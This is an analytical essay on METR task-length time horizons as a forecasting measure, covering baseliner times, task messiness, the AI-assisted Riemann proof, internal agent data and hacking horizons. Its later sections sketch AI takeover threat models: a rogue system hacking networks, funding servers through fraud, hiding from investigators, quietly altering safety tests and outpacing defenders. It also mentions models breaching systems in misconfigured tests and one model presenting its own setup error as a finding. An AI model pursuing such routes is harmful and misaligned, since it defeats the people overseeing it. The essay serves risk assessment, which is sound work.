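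On its results page, METR defines task length as the time a "human expert" needs. Kwa and colleagues specify that this expert knows the field but lacks the context that experienced employees have and most outside experts don't. A program's maintainer, for example, remembers earlier bugs, knows where to look for a new one, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The baseliners, the people METR timed, are skilled but lack this context, and most are from universities in the world's top 100. METR thinks top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

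### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues measured how much context speeds up work on a handful of real problems in METR's own code. METR staff who maintained the code fixed the problems as part of their normal work, and outside contractors then tried the same ones. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A maintainer fixed a missing-file error in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Another problem, in a statistical calculation, took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

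The researchers also gave the problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted. All 15 attempts at the statistical problem scored zero, although someone who knew the code needed only 20 minutes to solve it. A time horizon therefore seems to correspond better to a newcomer's work than to an insider's.

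Contractor hours are hard to convert into maintainer hours for longer tasks. In the two examples, the contractor needed 76 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer. If learning unfamiliar code adds about an hour and a half to any task, the difference hardly matters for a 27-hour task. If the ratios from the examples hold instead, 27 hours of a contractor's work is between 1.5 and 5.4 hours of a maintainer's. Two examples are too few to show which is right, and a whole organisation takes much longer to learn than one program. Kwa and colleagues chose to forecast a one-month horizon partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. They thought a system with that horizon might be able to pick up context as a new employee does.

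Human time also includes effort that an AI may not need. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up a particular network connection. This may partly explain why 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, since much of the recorded time on the shorter tasks has little to do with difficulty.

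### Failed attempts and estimated times

METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. If two people finish a task in four hours each and a third gives up after eight, METR's method gives a length of four hours. But the third person would have needed more than eight hours, and counting that attempt as even eight hours would raise the geometric mean to about five.

Kwa and colleagues left failures out because many of them were poor evidence of difficulty. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme rewarded guessing quickly or giving up early to move on to a task where they expected to earn more. METR's baseliners had a time horizon of 1.5 hours, well below the eight or so one might expect given that METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low. They accept that leaving failures out makes task lengths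 too short, especially for long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. If so, the models' time horizons understate their ability.

In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for the uncertainty in human times based on a few attempts or a rough estimate widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

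A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would matter more. It would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and testing the AI models more often would not reveal it. Doubling times still changed by less than 10%.

Stronger people may have taken on the harder tasks, which might bias the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The slower group would then need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. A model whose measured horizon rose from one hour to eight would have improved by four doublings instead of three, so the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one.

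Wrong estimates for long tasks could distort the growth rate in either direction. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that such errors could have led the group to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the original suite relied on estimates for 12% of its tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 relied on them for 29%. The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, so the part of the scale that matters most for dangerous projects has the fewest measurements of how long people take.

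The choice of people matters even more when researchers compare a model's reliability directly with that of the people chosen. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success threshold with the success rate of METR's baseliners at each task length. A model's horizon is the length of the longest task on which it is more reliable than the baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

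However, a slight change in either of two nearly parallel curves can move their crossing point a long way. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a horizon of more than 800,000 years in its title, but reports that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks. The same assumption moved the expected date of human-level performance much less, from early to late 2026.

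The following table applies the measured effects to a 27-hour horizon. They come from older tasks, so the results are only rough.

| Change to the human times | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|
| Timing maintainers instead of contractors, if the ratio holds for long tasks | 1.5 to 5.4 hours |
| Counting failed attempts | 35 to 40 hours |
| Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean | about 34 hours |
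| Correcting a systematic error as large as the spread between people | 12 or 62 hours |

At the recent pace of growth, even a factor of 18 corresponds to only 15 months of progress. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast but too large for deciding whether a particular model can carry out a particular attack, because the model's horizon could be above or below the attack's length.

### What a person knows before the clock starts

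In a comment on Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Byrnes objected that the time a person spends on a task leaves out the learning they bring to it. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could use intuitions built up over many years to answer in one second many string theory questions that were far beyond any AI in 2023. Byrnes suggested that the human in the comparison should start out knowing only what appears many times on the internet. He preferred to measure a task by how long it would take to train someone who has read the entire internet to do it, adapting a question in Cal Newport's book *Deep Work* about training a smart recent graduate.

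Byrnes also thought that what a person does during a month matters more than the length of time. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. By the end he had a large set of concepts specific to that device, and if someone proposed a weaker laser, he could immediately list the consequences. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but he expected AI to manage that soon. He thought language models would never manage the lidar work unless someone found new algorithms.

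Ngo replied that his scale already covered the lidar work. A month of original research is a one-month task, so it requires a 1-month AGI. Testing an AI only on the questions one expert had been studying would be "overfitting", and GPT-4 probably knew things about lidar in general that the expert didn't. He also disliked the training-time measure, because a graduate needs no training to finish a long video game or spend a month planning an event, and AI at the time could do neither. He expected that AI would soon write a passable summary of the book but would not beat an expert who had spent a month on it until much later, since the expert would be exploring a rich set of new concepts too.

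Ngo's reply works well for grading a system across most cognitive tasks, where a few questions that favour one expert make little difference. It works less well for threat models, which depend on particular tasks. A plan might require judging in seconds how an electricity grid will respond to a fault, which only an engineer who has run that grid for ten years may be able to do. If nobody has written down what that engineer knows, an AI would have to learn it, so the analyst should include the learning time in the task's length.

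### Work that only organisations do

METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require people to work together. Suppose 50 people spend a year building a satellite. The project takes 100,000 hours of labour but only 2,000 working hours from start to finish. One person working alone at the same pace would need at least 50 years, and would first have to learn the other 49 jobs. A system with a 2,000-hour horizon therefore matches the project's length in working hours from start to finish, but its horizon is only a fiftieth of the total labour.

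Ngo's (t,n) notation avoids this choice by keeping the time and the number of people separate, as in a (1 year, 50)-AGI. This is less misleading than a single total, but the pair can't be read off METR's chart, which has only one axis for human time. The notation also still requires a group of people who could do the work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

No human had finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, before AI helped produce one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. They could do this quickly because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

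This task has no length under METR's rules. METR's original suite included only tasks that at least one person had completed, and a geometric mean of successful times needs at least one success. Failed attempts show only that a proof takes longer than anyone has spent on one. The 167 years since 1859 are calendar time, during which different mathematicians worked on the problem and spent most of their time on other things.

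The proof's length is no better a guide. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives it as 17.4 million lines. Someone who wrote 100 lines every working day would need about 700 years to type it, but a person might find a much shorter route. Alessandro Masullo, who worked without AI, has a 940-page draft of a different proof, which he says is far from ready (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If Masullo completes it, the task will have a human time of some years, even though nothing about the AI will have changed. That figure would also leave out everyone who tried and failed, so it would have the same bias as METR's times for long tasks, but far more extreme.

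The time a person needs for a task also depends on when they live. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's last theorem, but he used mathematics that nobody had in 1900. Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician who has learned those ideas might then prove the hypothesis again in months.

If an analyst in October 2026 had guessed a length of 100 working years, or 200,000 hours, the illustrative logistic curve for a model with a 27-hour horizon would have given about a 0.05% chance of success. That curve describes software tasks and public models working alone, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude. AI systems have also tried many famous problems, so a success on one of them is less surprising than a success on a problem chosen in advance. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often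 chosen in advance. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The proof is also relevant to Byrnes's prediction. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure solving it would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains such ideas. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Claude may have built new concepts, as Byrnes did for his lidar, or solved the problem through an enormous amount of more ordinary work. In either case, an AI system helped to finish something people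 had failed to do for generations, so the fact that no human has done a task is weak evidence that AI can't do it.

### The length of a takeover

Everyone who has tried to conquer the world has failed, so under METR's rules a takeover has no length, just as the Riemann hypothesis had none. An analyst could pick one possible route and add up the time people would need for each part, such as breaking into networks, raising money and persuading officials, but the total would depend on whether those people were insiders or newcomers. It would be better to record the length as unknown. Calling it "centuries" would sound reassuring, but the Riemann case shows that such a figure should give little comfort.

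A takeover also differs from a theorem in having opponents, who might respond in time to stop it. The time they need to respond is therefore a useful second measure. Suppose a company's security team needs 48 hours to notice an intrusion, trace it and shut it out. An AI that can do the intruder's work in ten hours will finish first, whether that work would have taken a person 50 hours or 500. If the AI needs five days, the team will probably stop it. This comparison uses the AI's running time, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

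Defenders' hours are much easier to measure than the length of a takeover, because the defenders already do this work and the company can time them in an exercise on its own systems. Here the maintainers are the right people to time, since they will have to respond. Ngo's notation can describe such a team, for example as 20 people with 48 hours, although a real contest limits the AI's time too.

For contests between an AI and defenders, such as a large intrusion or an open takeover, the hours defenders need to respond are the better measure for deciding how much protection is enough. They can't replace an estimate of what the AI can do, because even a very slow defender is safe from a system that can't carry out the attack. They also help only once somebody has noticed that something is wrong, which may never happen with covert sabotage.

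How long defenders need also depends heavily on their tools. Reading the Riemann proof at one line per second would take a person about 4,800 hours, or more than two working years, but computer checkers verified it within about a day. Nobody has a comparable checker for a company's safety tests. If a misaligned model quietly altered one, the staff would have to find the change by reading and repeating the work themselves.

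## Unclear goals, slow feedback and other features of real work

Most paid work can't be checked the way a computer could check the Riemann proof, in which each step is either valid or invalid. If a manager asks an engineer for "a better checkout page", the engineer has to work out what the manager would count as better, avoid breaking the page for customers who are using it, and wait some weeks to see whether sales rise. METR calls features like these "messiness", and real projects often have them, though its test tasks mostly don't. If AI systems do much worse on messy work than on tidy work of the same length, a 27-hour time horizon overstates how close they are to being able to carry out dangerous projects.

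### METR's messiness score

For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messy and gave every task of a minute or longer one point for each feature it had. They didn't group the features, but most fit under three headings.

| Source of messiness | Features that METR counted |
|---|---|
| The goal is unclear | The instructions don't spell out how the work will be scored; a program can't do all the scoring; the solution has to work in cases that nobody mentioned |
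| Feedback is late or missing | The worker gets no means of checking the result; it is hard to tell what a different choice would have led to; starting again is difficult; some mistakes are irreversible |
| The surroundings change or push back | Things happen whether or not the worker acts; the work needs coordination in real time; an opponent takes advantage of poor moves |

The remaining features include limited resources, unfamiliar situations and information that the worker has to go and find.

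METR's tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messier tasks were harder for AI even when they took people equally long. Each extra point of messiness lowered the models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points, so three extra points would turn a 50% chance of success into about 26%. On the illustrative curve used earlier, that drop has the same effect as cutting the model's horizon from 27 hours to about eight.

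Extending the same line to much messier work gives implausible results. A model with a 50% chance on a task of average messiness would have a 3% chance on an equally long task with a messiness score of 9, and no chance on one above 9.4. The true relationship must flatten somewhere, but METR had no tasks messy enough to show where.

Success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau. If that holds generally, messiness delays AI systems but doesn't stop them. A drop in task length from 27 hours to eight corresponds to only about six months of progress at the recent pace.

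However, even the "messier half" was tidy compared with ordinary office work, and the comparison dates from March 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The trends for the messier and tidier halves could therefore have diverged since METR compared them.

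### Goals, feedback and opponents

A single score does not distinguish between kinds of messiness, although an AI system may handle one kind well and another badly.

A goal is usually unclear because whoever is doing the task doesn't know what somebody else wants. Programming skill alone doesn't reveal, for example, that a manager hates pop-up windows. The engineer building the checkout page can find out by asking the manager, looking at pages the manager has praised, or showing a rough version early. A model can do the same if it recognises that it doesn't know what the manager wants.

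Late feedback makes a model harder to train. It also lets an early mistake grow during a long project. A researcher who misreads a pilot study in January may not find out until the main study fails in October.

Active opponents are less of an obstacle to AI systems when feedback is quick. Computers passed the best human chess players decades ago, even though a chess opponent exploits weak moves. The rules of chess don't change, each game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Business rivals and police investigators are harder to practise against because they can change the rules, and each contest may happen only once.

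METR's original tasks mostly lacked these features. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the METR paper's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: automatic scoring, no other agents, few limits on resources, little penalty for a single mistake, and environments that mostly change only when the AI acts on them.

### Tasks without an answer key

In one of the judgment tasks from METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. A program can't score such a design, so METR's researchers scored them themselves. According to Newsroom America, they considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

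Models had still improved at it. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its staff would choose.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This isolates judgment better than designing an evaluation does, because the model only has to tell good reasoning from bad, without building anything or keeping track of a long project. The result is hard to interpret, though, because people set the standard for a good score, and a model could lose marks by disagreeing with them when they are wrong.

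These results don't yield a doubling time, because nobody knows how many doublings of a time horizon lie between the grades "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Every attempt takes an expert's time, and experts may become stricter or more lenient from year to year. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

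The judgment tasks therefore provide weak evidence about something the checkable tasks can't measure at all. In late 2026, models were below the standard of METR's staff, but much closer to it than a year before.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies can study messier work than outside testers can, because their researchers give real tasks to AI agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished such tasks without anyone intervening.

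| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises these figures. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the rise could reflect better agents, better choices about which tasks to give them, or both.

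Suppose that half of the tasks in March were routine and half were obscure, and that agents succeeded on 40% of the routine tasks and 6% of the obscure ones. The overall success rate would be 23%. If researchers then learned to keep the obscure tasks for themselves, the rate would rise to 40% without any improvement in the agents.

Researchers who come to trust the agents more can also hand over harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. OpenAI reported in September, in an earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026), that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. That makes it less likely that the whole rise in the success rate comes from researchers choosing easier work, but how much of it does is still unknown.

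The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were succeeding at about 35% of the delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which covers only well-defined tasks and doesn't require the system to succeed every time, but someone who read only the announcement would probably expect a higher success rate.

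Success also varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Ease of checking alone doesn't explain this difference, because engineers can test inference code, often within minutes, whereas a training run keeps changing while the agent watches it. The coding may be hard for other reasons, such as how much existing software the new code has to work with.

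Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", but in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. These researchers can notice and fix an agent's failures. A misaligned system working in secret would not have this help, so the unaided success rate is more relevant to threat models than the agents' value to OpenAI.

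### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his job over to AI, which failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, describes a larger attempt. Epoch gave six leading models regular tasks from five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees.

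The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The remaining 35% may be the hardest part, because models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup was at fault. No test failed and no error message appeared, so only the AI's own judgment could have caught the mistake.

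Fable 5.1 failed differently on the graphic, where the difficulty was working out what Epoch wanted. The model had many examples of Epoch's style but still packed in too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a clean chart.

Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's employee standard.

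These results look worse for AI for two reasons. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. If testers keep removing tasks AI can already do, the average score will understate progress. The standard also comes from people who know Epoch's habits well, so a skilled freelancer might fail some of the same tasks on a first attempt. METR's contractors had a similar disadvantage compared with the maintainers of its code.

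### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used this kind of evidence to argue directly against extrapolating from METR's chart. He took the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks into one number, and converted each model's score into an estimated METR horizon. He then compared these estimates with the companies' internal data and got the ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google at 80% success. Google's data came from the model card (a document describing a model's abilities and limits) for Gemini 4 Argon.

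The ratios for the *AI 2027* forecast were 111 and 114. Naam blamed benchmark design. Researchers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they end up with tidy ones.

His article also estimates 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' own 80% horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Several differences besides messiness contribute to this large gap.

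Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September, while METR's longest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success. Since 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's result suggests about five and a half hours at 80%. Replacing Naam's estimate with that figure lowers the ratio to OpenAI's data from 133 to about 27, and the ratio to Google's from 177 to about 36. The conversion between success rates therefore explains most of the largest ratios, but it leaves a gap close to the 33 and 41 that Naam leads with.

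The choice of an 80% success threshold also affects the comparison with METR. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, treating the groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% estimate requires extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table, but it is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is only about 12 times the estimate from OpenAI's figures.

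Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing that fifth from OpenAI's October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of nearly three, which is substantial but much less than 33. METR corrects or removes faulty tasks when it finds them, which biases its results in the opposite direction.

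Researchers' choices about what to delegate affect the comparison as well as the trend. If they mostly delegate work they expect agents to manage, the internal figures are too high for research as a whole, and the true gap is larger than Naam's. If they keep quick tasks for themselves because explaining them takes longer than doing them, the short tasks they do delegate may be unusually awkward, which would make the 80% horizon too short.

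The two sets of human times may also refer to different people. OpenAI's estimates may be for its own researchers, who already know the company's work, whereas METR times newcomers. The 12-fold gap at 50% success is within the range by which METR's maintainers outpaced its contractors, so unfamiliarity with a company's work could in principle explain all of it. Unfamiliarity would still limit an AI system working there, but developers might fix it by giving agents better records and a longer memory, without improving their judgment.

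Critics also suggested to Naam that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. He considers this irresponsible and wants all the companies to release such data. Until Anthropic does, nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents do better on messy work.

Naam also argued that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Fitting the same curve to the March figures shows that this is compatible with a doubling of success rates. The 50% horizon grew from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. If this rough fit is right, agents became able to finish many more long tasks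 but remained almost as likely to fail a short one.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a horizon on METR's chart as the length of task a company can safely leave to an agent. His ratios are weaker evidence about messiness itself, since differences in definitions could account for much of them. They are also weakest where a dangerous system could fail often and still do harm, because it wouldn't need an 80% success rate.

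### The case against METR's graph

In January 2026, Witkin argued that it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from METR's original results. He thought the paper should have led with a chart showing that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, because he considered these tasks the most realistic and so the most accurate picture.

That chart deserves attention, but its 30% average success rate can't replace a time horizon, because it depends on the lengths of the tasks as well as their messiness. It would be lower on a suite with more eight-hour tasks. The estimate of 8 percentage points per feature is better evidence about messiness because it accounts for task length. The 30% also describes models from early 2025 or earlier.

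Witkin's other objections concern METR's tasks and the people it timed on them. About a third of the tasks in the larger collection that METR drew its suite from had public solutions, which models might have memorised. He matched 35 of the suite's 46 task families to that collection and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Memorised answers would lengthen the measured time horizons, and would exaggerate the trend if newer models had memorised more of them. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so memorisation can't explain their progress in general, though it may still have inflated particular scores.

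He also objected that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. They earned $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task also received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received another bonus worth twice as much. For someone earning $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, another hour of work brings in $75, while being the fastest brings in $300. With three people per task, a one-in-three chance at that $300 is worth $100, so slowing down doesn't clearly pay. It pays even less if another task is waiting at the same hourly rate. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that people would guess or give up too soon.

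Witkin's best argument is that experts might save a much larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, which would compress the scale and lengthen the doubling time. He was replying to defenders of the chart, who often say that wrong human times would change every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Suppose an expert takes one minute on a one-minute task but only two hours on an eight-hour task. Progress from the first task to the second would then be 6.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and a doubling time of seven months would become nine. If experts were 18 times faster on the long task, the largest ratio that METR measured, the doubling time would become 13 months.

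In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times hardly changed and confidence intervals widened only slightly, which contradicts Witkin's claim that the uncertainty would be enormous. The reanalysis doesn't fully resolve the argument about compression, because it could only use times from the people METR had timed, few of whom were specialists in the exact task. Even with the larger correction, horizons would still grow exponentially, doubling about once a year.

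METR granted part of the criticism in a note on the limits of time horizons published the same month, saying it expected horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. But if horizons on messy work were 100 times shorter and grew just as quickly, they would trail by only about two years at the recent pace. Witkin's objections don't establish whether they are growing that quickly, which matters more than the size of the gap today.

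One reader replied to Witkin that the chart clearly contains some information, so people should ask how far it applies elsewhere and write down predictions. The evidence since January supports this view. OpenAI's agents improved on real research tasks while METR's horizons rose, as someone who trusted the chart would have predicted, but the agents remained far less reliable than you would expect from the horizons alone.

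### Messiness in a takeover

Every difference METR lists between tests and real work would make a takeover harder than a test task of the same length. A takeover would involve other people and AI systems, resources would be scarce, a single mistake could ruin the attempt, and the situation would keep changing. No program could score the AI's progress.

Unclear goals might be less of an obstacle for a misaligned AI pursuing its own goal, because it doesn't have to satisfy a client. An AI working for Epoch has to guess what Epoch wants, and it produced a cluttered chart because it guessed wrong. A misaligned AI may still have to predict people, for example to judge which changes to a safety test a reviewer would notice, but it doesn't need to share their taste. Poor results on work that depends on an organisation's preferences are therefore weaker evidence that an AI lacks the capabilities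 a misalignment threat requires.

GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment is more reassuring. A system planning a takeover would often have to rely on evidence it had produced itself to judge whether its plan was working. If an official stops answering its messages, the official may have lost interest or called the police. A system that mistakes its own errors for facts about the world would probably misread such signs, and if feedback came late, it could carry on for weeks before anything corrected it.

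Opponents would also adapt. Suppose a rogue system pays for servers with money from online fraud. Once a bank recognises the pattern, it blocks the payments and warns other banks, so a method that worked a hundred times may stop working everywhere within a day. The system then has to find another method before its servers run out of credit. A fixed test with the same number of working hours doesn't include this pressure.

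Rehearsal is the hardest thing to replace. A system could practise parts of a plan in simulation, or against copies of itself playing the defenders. That would help most where the simulation was accurate, as with a copy of a known computer network. It would help much less with predicting how a government would react to an unprecedented event, because nobody knows what an accurate simulation of that would look like.

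People defending against an AI takeover would face the same uncertainty. No security service has experience with a real attempt, and its staff would also have to act on late and confusing evidence. Messiness makes a complicated plan less likely to work as intended, but it can also slow the response. It protects people most when the AI's plan depends on many steps and the failure of any one of them would stop it.

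### Dangerous work with quick feedback

Some threatening work is hardly messy. To find a flaw in a widely used program, an AI can run its own copy and feed it thousands of strange inputs. It can usually tell within seconds whether the program crashes. If it does, the AI can try to turn the fault into a way of taking control, and can again see at once whether the attempt worked.

This work has nearly all the features that make METR's tasks tidy: a clear goal, fast feedback, fixed surroundings and no penalty for mistakes. Discounting METR's time horizons for messiness would therefore be a mistake. Horizons measured on METR's checkable tasks could even understate the danger, because they describe single attempts, and a system with its own copy can make thousands of attempts.

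Using the flaw against a live target is messier. The target may have a different version of the program or an alarm that the copy lacked, and a failed attempt may alert its staff. Still, some of this work can be easy. The Claude models got into poorly protected real systems during misconfigured tests.

Defenders benefit from quick feedback too. They can search the same program for flaws, confirm each one in the same way and check that a patch fixes it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who searches first and how quickly users install patches. Installation is often the slowest and messiest step.

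An analyst who discounts test results by the same amount for every step of a threat model will therefore worry too little about some steps and too much about others. Separate estimates of each step's messiness are rough, but they show where test results are a reasonable guide.

| Step | Usual time to feedback | Who pushes back | How well tidy tests predict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in a program that anyone can download | Seconds | Nobody | Well |
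| Use the flaw on a live network | Minutes to days | Security staff, once they notice | Partly |
| Earn money to pay for servers | Days to weeks | Competitors, banks and fraud teams | Poorly |
| Stay hidden for a year | Often none until someone finds the system | Investigators | Very poorly |

The last step, hiding, is messier than its length suggests. It may take only a few minutes of work a day, but a quiet week could mean either that nobody suspects anything or that investigators are watching and waiting.

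## Which kind of work the horizon should be measured on

A rogue system that breaks into networks, earns money and hides from investigators needs several skills, and it may be far better at some than at others. It therefore has a separate time horizon for each kind of work. As an extreme case, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that chess programs plausibly have horizons of years, although they can't do other kinds of work.

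Anyone who compares a dangerous project with a model's time horizon has to choose one of these horizons. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported is for checkable technical tasks, so it is the right one only if such work decides whether the project succeeds.

### METR's comparison in 2025

To find out whether its results on software were unusual, METR took nine existing benchmarks with published scores and estimated how long people would need for the tasks in them. It ran almost no new experiments. Some of these estimates were rough. Thomas Kwa, who did much of this work, timed himself on competition mathematics problems and got 24 of 28 right. For programming puzzles, he used the times he remembered from practising for job interviews. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success on an hour-long task.

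Where a benchmark had separate scores for easier and harder questions, METR fitted its usual curve to them. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on its own software tasks, and calculated which horizon would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

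Software was typical of intellectual tasks. Science questions, competition mathematics and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites by clicking and typing, were 40 to 100 times shorter, roughly two years behind, but growing about as fast. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

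METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but benchmarks are a biased sample of work. They are usually cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and people may tend to publish them in areas where progress is about to happen. Growth rates have also differed since then. Epoch AI found an acceleration in most of its measures but not in one, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools.

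METR left video out of its main comparison because the length of a video hardly predicted how difficult the questions about it were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes, but answering a question about a long film may require watching only three scenes. METR excluded a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Below that threshold, it thought a percentage score would be more informative than a horizon.

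### Hacking

METR's study didn't cover hacking, but other researchers have since applied its method to it. The earliest estimate, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), gave the best models of mid-2025 a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. A follow-up by the same author, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), listed the weaknesses of that estimate: each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the data on longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

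Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in 2026, with 291 tasks and time estimates calibrated by ten professional hackers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that Lyptus measured horizons of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

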